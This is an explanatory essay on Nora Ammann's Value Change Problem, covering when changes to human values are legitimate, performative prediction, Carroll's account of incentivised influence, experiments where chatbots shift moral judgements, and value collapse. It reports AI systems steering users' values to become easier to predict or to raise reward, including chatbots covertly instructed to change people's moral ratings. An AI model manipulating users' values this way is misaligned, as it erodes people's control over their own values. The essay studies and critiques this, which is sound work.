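# Nora Ammann on value drift and AI's influence on human values

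## What counts as a change of values, and when it is legitimate

The Value Change Problem is the problem of building AI systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent those values from changing legitimately. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, named the problem in October 2023 in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, often start by asking which values a system should serve. Ammann worries that the values of the people it serves will change, and that the system may be one of the causes.

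Ammann co-founded PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), which brings ideas from other sciences into AI safety. She led it from 2021 until she joined the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). While writing the sequence, she also belonged to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University. She now runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which develops mathematical methods for assuring that software and control systems behave as specified. She took over from the programme's founding director, as ARIA announced in *Term-limited by design* (2026).

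Her argument has three premises:

1. Human values are malleable. They can change, and over a life they typically do.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and they are becoming more able to do so.

If all three premises hold, Ammann concludes, AI designers have to find out how their systems change values and learn to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They then have to build systems that cause no illegitimate change and leave room for the legitimate kind. The abstract of her academic version, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, written for a workshop at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, has the same structure. She spends little time on the third premise, which needs little defence because values change largely through new information, new experience and reflection, and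 media feeds, teaching software and personal assistants all affect these. She then discusses two dangers: performative prediction, in which a system alters the people it predicts, and value collapse, in which explicit measures narrow what people notice and care about. Neither would be the kind of danger she has in mind if the first two premises were false.

Ammann's subject is the values of people and societies. "Value drift", a more familiar term in AI safety, also covers unintended change in an AI system's own goals, as in LessWrong's short entry on *value drift*. That is a separate subject, which other authors have written about. Garrett Baker, in *Value drift threat models* (2023), imagines a capable AI with many separate drives, one of which is care for humans. It builds a successor, which builds another. Power-seeking and tool building survive each handover because they are useful in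 almost any environment. Care for humans lacks this advantage, each generation understands it a little differently, and it eventually disappears. In November 2025 Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the more general Alignment Drift Hypothesis, the claim that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select each modification for good scores on fixed, unreliable measures of alignment. In their small experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They judged the hypothesis probably false for the language-model agents of the day and left it open for stronger ones. Ammann's problem would remain even if the hypothesis is false, since an AI whose own goals never change could still change the people who use it.

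### Three kinds of change, and a test

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) illustrates three kinds of value change. Anna eats meat, comes to believe that animals matter morally, and becomes vegetarian. Ammann calls this value replacement, in which a new value replaces an old one on the same question. Bob values courage and comes to value compassion as well, which is value development, because he gains a value and loses none. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and her change is value refinement, because she later widened the idea to cover misleading people without saying anything false. Ammann does not insist that every change fits exactly one of these kinds.

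In all these cases, the person now reasons and behaves differently in some substantial way. This excludes someone who acts against her values with a gun to her head, since only her behaviour has changed.

A further, more important condition is that the change could have gone another way. Clara might have come to care about whether people are honest from duty or from virtue, or she might have settled on a view about white lies. If her path had been inevitable, a sceptic could say that nothing changed and that a value she had held all along merely unfolded. Ammann says the alternative path must have been open "in the relevant sense", and admits that this phrase leaves a lot unexplained. It has to be read fairly loosely, because a strict determinist would deny that anything could have gone otherwise. She recommends the everyday reading, that different experiences or different company would have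 led Clara to different values.

Ammann's first evidence that values are malleable comes from childhood. A child who wants to be a vet may grow into someone who cares about music and wants to be a violinist, and no child has settled views on marriage or pacifism. One objection is that the adult's values could already be present in latent form. Ammann responds with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious, who might become a pacifist or might equally come to believe that a state with a monopoly on force keeps violence down. If the outcome depends on what the child goes through, the early inclination never contained the adult value, and the values are malleable in her sense. If the outcome was settled from the start but observers cannot see it, positing latent values adds something hidden without improving predictions, which is a reason to disregard them but not a refutation.

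### The argument from open-endedness

Asked for a single argument, Ammann would give this one. Step by step, it runs:

1. Humans are bounded: they have limited cognitive resources.
2. They therefore do not come into the world with a complete representation of it, or even a full list of the possibilities.
3. So they sometimes meet situations that they have never considered and towards which they have no evaluative stance.
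4. To function in such a world, they must sometimes form a stance on something new.
5. They cannot have held that stance latently, since they had no representation of the thing it is about.
6. Forming it is therefore a genuine change of values.

Ammann takes her examples from technology. New contraceptives changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women. Artificial wombs, if they are developed, will affect what people value about parenthood and gender in ways nobody can now predict with confidence.

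Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute, but step 5 is more open to challenge. People can use a general value to judge things they had never imagined. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering, for example, needs facts about artificial wombs to form a view of them, but doesn't need a new value. So the argument shows that people must keep forming new evaluations. Whether their deepest values also change depends on whether people have deep values that are fixed and general enough to settle every new case.

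### Do only the instrumental values change?

Suppose a woman likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because she believes there are some inside. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it. Her desire for the box was instrumental, meaning she wanted it as a means to something else, and her liking for chocolates did not change. The objection is that every apparent change of values has this form. On this view, when Garry, another of Ammann's characters, learns to love poetry, he has only discovered a new way to get pleasure, which he wanted all along.

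Ammann accepts that some values are more fundamental than others, if that means only that they change less easily. Not wanting to be hungry, for example, is more deeply wired than a taste for one food over another. She objects to the stronger claim that fundamental values never change, because anyone can defend it, whatever people do, by positing a higher value above the one that changed: chocolates above a particular box of chocolates, tasty food above chocolates, pleasure above tasty food. The higher the value, the less it helps predict what someone will do. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take up jazz.

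She also thinks the habit is harmful. Garry's friend Harriet can describe what she finds marvellous in particular poems or call poetry an effective strategy for seeking pleasure, but only the first, richer description is likely to interest Garry. Ammann draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people cannot reason well about what is good without specific, richly descriptive evaluative concepts.

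These replies are arguments against the claim that people behave as if their values were fixed. A LessWrong commenter on the sequence made a different claim, about what people should want. The commenter wrote that our real, endorsed values are the terminal ones, which we hold for their own sake, and that these are exactly the values we do not want to lose or have modified. The commenter accepted that preferences about how to organise society should change over time, but took this to show that those preferences are not terminal, and that the terminal values in this area are "meta-values" about how the others should change.

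Ammann's point about prediction does not address this. But the commenter also concedes that people are not coherent enough to have immutable terminal values, that their values drift, and that they confuse terminal values with instrumental ones. That is more or less Ammann's first premise about human beings. And a fixed meta-value such as "my values should change only through processes that I direct" would place much the same requirement on an AI system as her account of legitimacy. Unlike Ammann, though, the commenter wants people to work out their terminal values and then keep them unchanged, so that alignment only has to deal with those values. This requires someone to sort human motives into terminal and instrumental, and it is not obvious that anyone can. In another online exchange, one writer predicted that people would lock in their terminal values once superintelligent AI arrives,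 and another replied that he could not see how to do the sorting even for food, since some people eat to live, some live to eat, and many have never thought about it. If the sorting goes wrong, people could lock in values suited to circumstances that no longer exist.

### Can it be rational to change one's values?

Ammann remarks in a footnote that expected utility theory, the standard formal theory of rational choice, has to treat any change of values as undesirable drift or a failure of rationality. The reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. An agent ranks outcomes by a utility function u. Action A is best by u, and action B is best by some other function v. The agent will later do A if it keeps u, and B if it switches to v. By definition, the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. Judged by its current values, then, the agent gains nothing by switching and usually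 loses something, unless the switch brings some separate reward.

A utility maximiser does not strictly have to resist changes to its values. The axioms of utility theory constrain an agent's preferences at one time, but they don't determine whether those preferences may change later. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes how to design an agent that maximises u before a transition and v after it, and that gains no utility from blocking or encouraging the switch, at least for the kinds of update its programmers told it to accept. But such an agent has to be specially designed, and it is only indifferent to the change, whereas people sometimes seek out new values.

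L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences. Villiger's overview of the debate distinguishes two ways they change people. People learn something they could not have learned without the experience, and their point of view changes radically. Paul (2019) uses the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. Even if you know as much beforehand as any human can, you do not know what being a vampire will be like. Becoming a parent is an everyday example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, other people's testimony cannot tell you what parenthood will be like for you, so you cannot straightforwardly compare the value of having a child with the value of not having one. Ammann concludes that values change, since most people go through at least one such experience and do not go out of their way to avoid it.

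Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, in which a person wants to want something and works towards wanting it. Someone may want to appreciate haute cuisine, or to become brave, before she can fully see what is good about either. Such a person acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

In the comments under her second post, Ammann compares Paul and Callard. She reads Paul as treating transformative change as something close to a glitch in human rationality that we have to live with, and Callard as showing how a person can develop new values rationally. The problem underlying both accounts is that there is no neutral standard for judging the change, which may look irrational by the old self's standards and sensible by the new self's. It is hard to say whether a change of values was good for the same reason, so Ammann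 asks how the change came about.

### Legitimacy as a property of the process

Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. For her, the legitimacy of a change of values likewise depends on the process that produced it, whatever the resulting values. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some cases may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

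To hold the result constant, Ammann gives three people the same new value, a love of jazz. Daniel (the post calls him David at first) falls asleep at a concert a jazz-loving friend took him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, struggles to pay attention, and eventually loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Ammann expects most people to find Elsa's change objectionable and Daniel's fine. Jazz cannot be the reason, since both end up loving it.

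In Ammann's explanation, Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then worked on her psychology in ways that took that control away.

Finley's case is harder to judge. A recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, shows Finley video after video about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley, who had no prior inkling that jazz was worth pursuing, is obsessed. The company's commercial incentives shaped the recommendations, and platforms of this kind can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and reconsider. Yet nobody coerced Finley the way the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann finds aspects of both legitimacy and illegitimacy here, and acknowledges that self-determination alone does not settle everything. This is a real limitation,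 because of the three cases, Finley's most resembles what AI systems do to people every day.

A commenter on the post thought the cult a poor example, arguing that cults are bad at keeping their members. This does little harm to the example, which only has to be possible. The commenter's better point is that people take on the values of every new social group they join, at first as a sort of mask, which then becomes part of them. Hardly anyone objects to this. Such a person neither aspires to the new values, as Daniel does, nor is held captive, as Elsa is. If Finley's case is suspect, we need a further argument for why this one is not.

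### Two cases that strain the criterion

The commenter then considered two possible rules. The first was that a change is illegitimate when something physically rearranges the brain, as an iron rod through the skull would. But antidepressants also act on the brain, and few people want to call recovery from depression illegitimate. The second was that what matters might be whether the person took the drug voluntarily. The commenter questioned whether this rule could handle a patient who agrees to take an antidepressant and, by rare bad luck, develops schizophrenia.

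The last example is a pill that pays its taker a million dollars and makes him one per cent more like a mass murderer. Each dose makes him more willing to take the next. His power to stop depends on his wanting to stop, and the pill weakens that wish. On a quick reading, Ammann's criterion would still count the whole process as legitimate, because each dose is voluntary and he could stop after any of them. The criterion cannot simply exclude changes that reinforce themselves, because Daniel's does too. The more he enjoys jazz, the more concerts he goes to. The pill taker might sign a contract beforehand that limits what his later self may do. That would protect the values he starts with, but it would take the power to redirect the process away from the person he has become. The commenter did not know whether such a contract would be legitimate, and Ammann's account does not settle the question,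 because it leaves open whether the control that counts belongs to the earlier self or the later one.

A version of this difficulty exists in real life. Another reader pointed out that powerful people have long changed others' values for their own ends, such as by whipping up jingoism or getting employees to value professional success more than the money and the work itself can explain. Ammann agreed and replied that nobody judges legitimacy from outside, because everyone is already part of a collective history of changing values, which affects both what people can know and what they care about. People who try to determine their own values may have been shaped partly by changes that would fail her test.

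In the opposite hard case, a change is good for someone, and both her present self and a wiser, better-informed version of her would endorse it, but it cannot be stopped once begun. A commenter compared this to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway risks injury. Ammann's criterion counts against such a change, which the commenter took to mean that a change can be illegitimate and still acceptable.

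Ammann saw the appeal of this, but replied that there may be no single wiser version of a person, only several who disagree, and that in practice nobody knows what any of them would endorse. She conceded that using legitimacy as the criterion has a flavour of "limited ambition", because it will sometimes mean forgoing changes that would have been good from many points of view. For example, this criterion would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for every person involved. She accepts this limitation because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

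That seems right as a rule for what a powerful system may do to other people, since they also have to trust whoever builds such a button about what it does. It fits less well with what people do to themselves. Having a child is a central example in her own case for malleability, and it is this kind of change, because the parent can neither foresee it nor call it off halfway. For parenthood to count as legitimate, entering freely has to matter a great deal, but Elsa may have entered freely too. The difference is presumably that no one designed the child to take away the parent's judgement.

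## How AI systems could change people's values illegitimately

A system that predicts people's choices can become more accurate by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. Ammann's first threat model, in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* (2023), is about the second. If a system's predictions about what people want influence what they want, it can become more accurate by changing their values.

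Suppose a viewer chooses jazz on 60 per cent of evenings and comedy on the rest. A video platform with no other data about him predicts most accurately by guessing jazz every time, and it is wrong on 40 per cent of evenings. It could improve its predictions by detecting that he watches comedy whenever he gets home late. Or it could keep predicting jazz and put jazz at the top of his screen until he chooses it on 90 per cent of evenings. Its error would then fall to 10 per cent without any new information about him.

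### Learning and steering

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model and defined its performative risk as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people are exposed to the model's predictions, and Z is one data point from it, such as a viewer's characteristics and what he watched. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on that data point, and E denotes the average over data points drawn from D(θ). Performative risk is therefore a model's average error on behaviour that the model has helped to produce.

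In a later survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split this quantity in two. Let φ be the model in use now, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by people responding to the new model, and reducing it is steering. For the jazz viewer, the sum is 0.4 + (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.1, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

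A platform can steer people without intending to. For example, two groups of viewers might choose jazz 60 and 40 per cent of the time if left alone, but move one percentage point up or down for every four points the platform's forecast is above or below 50 per cent. This adds numbers to an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. If the platform repeatedly refits its model to the latest data, both its forecasts and the viewers' behaviour settle at about 63 and 37 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data it produces. If the platform instead picks the model with the lowest performative risk, using squared error as the loss, it forecasts 70 and 30 per cent, and the viewers end up at 65 and 35. These forecasts are more extreme than the viewers' behaviour, but their average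 loss is lower because they make the viewers' choices less uncertain. In both cases, the two groups end up further apart than they began.

How far a firm could push people in this way is its performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed as a tool for competition policy. They define it as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], with the sum running over every u in U.

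U is the set of users, and |U| is the number of users. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the predictors it could deploy. z(u) is the current data on user u, z_f(u) is the data on that user if the firm takes action f, and dist is the distance measure the investigator chooses. E is the average over chance. "Sup", short for supremum, is the largest average change that any available action could cause. Suppose the jazz viewer is the only user and z(u) is his share of jazz evenings. Moving him from 60 to 90 per cent would show that the firm has a performative power of at least 0.3. If the firm could also push him down to 10 per cent, its power would be at least 0.5, even if it never did so.

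Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power gains little from steering people and may as well learn to predict their behaviour instead. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most performative power and personalisation increases it, while two competing firms offering perfect substitutes can have none.

### From recommenders to burger and fries

Ammann extends the argument from recommenders to personal assistants. Nobody can specify everything they want in every situation, so an assistant has to predict some of it. Her example is an assistant that helps her choose food. She occasionally likes to explore unfamiliar dishes, and its predictions are most likely to fail then. The assistant could improve its performance measures by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for burger and fries. Her tastes would be poorer, and she would lose some control over what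 she values. This can happen without malice, as a side effect of how the system works. Ammann expects the same mechanism to affect politics and personal relationships as people use such systems more widely.

Performative power measures only behaviour, such as hours watched, but the argument is about values. A viewer who clicks on whatever is at the top of the screen may go back to his old habits as soon as the order changes. Ammann acknowledges in a footnote that value change may not explain all of a shift in behaviour, but says it typically explains a non-trivial part. That is plausible for someone who spends years on a platform, but it needs separate evidence.

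Steering people's values is also not always illegitimate. Ammann classes value change driven by performative power as illegitimate, because the people affected had no meaningful part in it and the platform's design made it harder for them to change course. But in her earlier post, she considered Finley's recommender-driven obsession with jazz partly legitimate. The earlier judgement seems better, because performative power measures how much people would change, not whether they could have stopped. Someone who joins a music service to broaden his taste, and can easily switch off its suggestions, may change a great deal while staying in control.

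Ammann also says that the pressure towards predictability is well documented, and cites studies of "popularity bias", in which platforms recommend a narrower range of content. These would be studies of what platforms show people, which isn't the same as what people value. One of her three references, Chechkin et al. (2007), appears to be a mistake. The matching work is *Homogenization* by Chechkin, Piatnitski and Shamaev (2007), a monograph on partial differential equations that uses the word in a sense unrelated to culture.

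### Accidental and incentivised influence

The longest criticism of the post came from Micah Carroll, who studies how recommenders affect preferences. Carroll called it a "small misconception" that AI systems will try to make people more predictable. Most recommenders at the time were myopic: they chose the item a user was most likely to engage with immediately and ignored later effects. Clickbait can get the next click but leave the user harder to predict afterwards. A system might even benefit from making someone's values change constantly, as long as they stayed within a range where it could easily score highly.

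Carroll distinguished accidental influence, which is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, from incentivised influence, where changing people helps the system reach its objective and training leads it to change them. He put popularity bias in the accidental category and compared it to the way television changed how people produce and consume information. He thought incentivised influence is what worries most people, and he considered performative power a misleading way to analyse it because the concept covers only one step ahead and implies that the trouble comes from greedy firms.

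His own account uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over many steps. Designers write a long-term objective for an assistant but get the part about acceptable value change wrong, because nobody knows how to specify it. Training then favours actions that lead to high-reward states of the world. Those states include the user's values, so the system ends up moving the values to wherever the reward is highest. This could happen even if the firm wanted only what was best for its users.

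Ammann basically agreed that the pressure towards predictability comes from performative prediction combined with the "economic logic" in which firms use it, and said that her post had not made this clear. She added that it would be extremely hard to keep AI out of that logic, and that whether influence counts as incentivised depends on where one draws the boundary of the optimising system. Her concession makes the burger-and-fries case less general. An assistant rewarded for users' delight at new restaurants might push the other way and make its user restless. The remaining danger is that people's values shift towards whatever scores best on the objective, which will sometimes mean simpler values.

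Carroll had already tested part of his account in a simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The long-term recommender drove simulated users away from their original preferences and concentrated them in one region of preference space, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers had designed the simulation so that users in some regions chose less randomly and were therefore easier to engage. The result shows that a planning system will exploit such an incentive if there is one, but it does not show how often real platforms have it.

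Carroll and colleagues judged the shifts against "natural preference shifts", which are ideally the changes a person would undergo if they had access to all content, could process it and fully controlled how their preferences developed. Nobody can observe such a person, so they approximated these shifts with those of users who see random recommendations. They then scored what users had chosen under each recommender by the preferences those users would have had under the random one. The long-term recommender scored higher than the myopic one on engagement (7.49 versus 5.71) but lower on this measure (−1.09 versus 2.01). Training the long-term recommender with a penalty for straying from natural and initial preferences raised its score on this measure to 4.57 and lowered engagement to 5.28.

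In his comment, Carroll offered this measure as a way to make legitimacy concrete. A computer can estimate it, but it tests something different from Ammann's criterion. If Daniel had used an AI tutor to learn to love jazz, he would have directed the whole process, yet the measure could count his new taste against the tutor because he would not have acquired it alone. If Elsa already belonged to her cult when she got an assistant, the cult's values would be part of her baseline. Carroll accepted that his standard might block beneficial changes, but defended it as a limit on how bad the system's effects could get.

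### Experiments on opinions, moral judgements and values

Researchers have repeatedly shown that language models can move people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which shifted both what they wrote and their answers to a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes similar results from two preregistered experiments on biased autocomplete suggestions, with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A person's opinion on felon voting can change without a change in their values, for instance because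 they have met a new argument about its effects.

Two experiments from April 2026 come closer to values by measuring moral judgements. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One argued from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the two versions, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

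Lyu and colleagues read this as "deep internalization". But people judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered the arguments. Their second study, with 274 Americans and a control group that used no chatbot, partly addresses this problem by adding 11 policy proposals that the chatbots had not discussed. The rule-based chatbot strengthened deontological inclinations by 0.77 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the researchers linked this statistically to lower willingness to vote for all 11 proposals. The utilitarian chatbot also shifted moral inclinations, by 0.67 standard deviations, but they found no resulting effect on views of any policy.

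In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their rating, and had neutral conversations about the others. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to change their views.

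A weakness of the design is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this explanation, but randomly assigning the direction would be more convincing. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, though one might expect this to change along with a deeply held value.

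We can't tell from either experiment how an AI argument compares with the same argument from a person. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) has the same limitation, because no group read counterarguments from a human. After reading a model's counterarguments, about 32 per cent of its participants reversed their judgement on one version of the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several, and about 37 per cent did so on another.

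*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of values, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of broad human values. A conversation of at most ten minutes shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with a control group whose AI was not interactive. The shift was in the same direction for three language models. But it faded quickly, so it looks more like a change in what was on people's minds than a lasting change of values. It could still matter to someone who makes a decision during the conversation.

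### What happens in ordinary use

The experiments show that models can influence people, mostly when researchers set them up to do so. To study everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They looked for, among other things, "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand moral judgements over to the assistant. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which users did this systematically. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for distortion of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

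In the cases of moral delegation, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. The researchers found some people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but their method could hardly have found one, since users had to recognise the harm and mention it in the same conversation. The study would also miss a gradual change of values over months, because it measured behaviour only within single conversations.

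It did find that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion potential got more thumbs-up than average. This bears on Carroll's account because developers still use human feedback to train assistants, so this approval could reward a system for taking over people's judgements without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. If so, an assistant that always handed moral questions back to its users would deny them something they want.

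## How AI systems could stop people's values from developing

Ammann's second threat model concerns legitimate value changes that never happen. In her view, an AI assistant could harm its users by keeping their values as they are, even if it never pushed them towards anything. This harm is hard to see because nobody can point to a value that a person never developed, such as the love of jazz that Daniel would have acquired if his friend had taken him to a different concert.

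### Why blocking a change would be a harm

Preventing a change of values doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, even if the change would have been legitimate. Ammann begins with a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops its members from taking up pursuits that might change their values. Most people would call such a society authoritarian, and she uses two ideas of freedom to explain why. Philip Pettit's republican freedom is freedom from arbitrary power. Charles Taylor describes freedom as self-determination, the extent to which people decide who they are and what shape their lives take.

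Ammann adds three arguments for protecting everyone's freedom to develop their values. Kant held that we should act towards others as we would want everyone to act, so someone who wants room to develop her own values should want it for others too. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it, and Ammann thinks they would choose rules that protect everyone's ability to develop their values. Mill argued that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should leave room to change their minds while acting on their best current view.

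Pettit's idea explains what is wrong with the authoritarian society, but it requires someone who holds power, and in many of Ammann's AI cases nobody has decided to hold anyone back. Taylor's idea fits these cases better, though it is hard to say how many of her values a person has to determine herself when so many come from family and culture. In *Value Capture* (2024), C. Thi Nguyen says he gave up an earlier argument from autonomy for this reason. Kant's argument extends to other people a wish that a person already has, so it has little force against someone who hopes never to change. Rawls's argument is slightly stronger, because a person who doesn't know whether she will want to change loses little by protecting the option.

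Mill's argument is the strongest because it also applies to people who are content with their values. It assumes that values can be mistaken, and that people who are free to revise them will correct more mistakes than they make. Nguyen's version assumes less. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people try out goals and learn from interest or boredom whether those goals suit them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes and was miserable. He then looked for elegant routes he could climb with control, and he flourished. A person who cannot make such adjustments may go on living by values that suit her badly, even if no one has power over her.

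### Value collapse and value capture

Ammann's mechanism for blocked change is Nguyen's value collapse. In the case of school grades, it works like this:

1. Values direct attention. A teacher who values curiosity notices it in her students.
2. An explicit measure sharpens the limits of attention. A grade average makes clear what counts, and so also what does not.
3. People stop noticing what lies outside. Wisdom, curiosity and a sense of civic duty hardly affect the average, so teachers and students look for them less.
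4. Error metabolism weakens. Ammann takes this term from the philosopher William Wimsatt for the capacity to notice mistakes and correct them over time. Teachers who no longer look for curiosity are unlikely to realise that grades miss it.
5. The measure comes to dominate. People make decisions by it, and the values it never captured fade.

The fourth step matters most. All measures leave something out, and people can fix a bad one if they keep comparing it with experience. But value collapse takes away the experiences that would have shown them what was wrong with the measure.

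Value capture, a related idea, happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enter a setting that offers a simplified version, often a number, and that version takes over their reasoning unchanged. Nguyen tells of a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached the daily step count on their Fitbits. Using a step count as a rough guide, and checking now and then whether it makes one feel better, is not capture. Capture also differs from value collapse, in which an explicit value narrows a person's attention. Nguyen's abstract in *Colloquia 2020* (2020), a University of British Columbia lecture listing, presents collapse as a result of capture, but a person could also cause her own collapse by writing a rigid definition of a good life.

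Value capture can be entirely voluntary. People buy Fitbits, for example, because they want the motivation. This poses a difficulty for Ammann's account of legitimacy, which depends on whether the person directs the change and can stop it. Someone who chooses to live by a step count may meet both conditions and still become less able to notice that she should stop.

The best evidence Nguyen cites is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, choosing one often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions the sociologists studied seemed to assume that they should get into the highest-ranked school possible. Schools with distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, lost donations and applicants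 when they fell in the rankings, and most gave up those missions. The schools may only have been responding to incentives, so the applicants are better evidence of changed values, though some of them were also thinking of employers who read the rankings.

### Hiring and hobbies

Ammann expects AI to intensify value collapse because it can optimise stated criteria more strongly and people can use it in more areas of life.

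She illustrates the first with job applications. Suppose a firm gets 200 applications for each job, scores them on exam results and years of experience, and interviews ten people. Twenty applicants have run a difficult project outside work. This predicts success in the job better than either criterion, but the firm doesn't know that, and none of the twenty is in the top ten by score. A human reader picks eight of the top ten and, out of inconsistency or curiosity, two at random from the rest. The chance that at least one of those two has run such a project is about 20 per cent, or about 67 per cent over five rounds of hiring. Once the firm meets such a person, it may realise what its criteria are missing and add a new one.

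An automated filter picks the top ten every time, so the chance is zero however many rounds there are. By the firm's own criteria, the filter does better than the human reader in every round, so the firm has no reason to suspect that the criteria are incomplete. Ammann adds that a human reader may also learn about the job itself, for example that the firm should be hiring for a different role.

Unlike the reader in this example, real readers don't stray from the criteria at random. They may favour people who resemble them, which is one reason to have fixed criteria. A filter could also reserve two of the ten interviews for applicants drawn by lot, which would give the same 20 per cent chance without the favouritism. So the firm's loss comes from optimising without exploring, which it could avoid while still using AI. Ammann allows for this when she says that strengthening error metabolism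 by some other means might fully solve the problem.

Ammann's example of wider use is George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up or which community to join. If the assistant serves a fixed, assumed set of values, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to discover something he would never have thought of. For example, if he likes running and chess, the assistant might suggest cycling and Go but never mention a choir. A friend's suggestions might be just as narrow, but George has several friends, and he may ask the same assistant about his reading, career and holidays too.

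Ammann does not want to do away with measures. Grades let people compare a student's work in maths and history, and numbers in general are useful because they can be used easily across contexts. She says explicit measures tend to narrow attention, not that they always do. Nguyen thinks a precise shared target is justified despite its drawbacks for vaccination or carbon emissions, but sees much less to gain from one for fitness or music. Ammann also thinks AI could help people develop their values, but she sees the illegitimate exploitation of their malleability as more imminent.

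### Assistants that can ask questions

Ammann was writing in 2023 about systems that optimise fixed criteria. A firm can now ask a language model to point out interesting applicants its criteria would reject, and to question those criteria. George's assistant can ask what he enjoyed as a child and then suggest the choir. These uses weaken her claim that AI will narrow people's values by default. Conversation may also suit Nguyen's proposed remedy, which is to approach values in a playful or aesthetic way that leaves open what matters (abstract on the University of Oslo's page *C. Thi Nguyen*, 2022).

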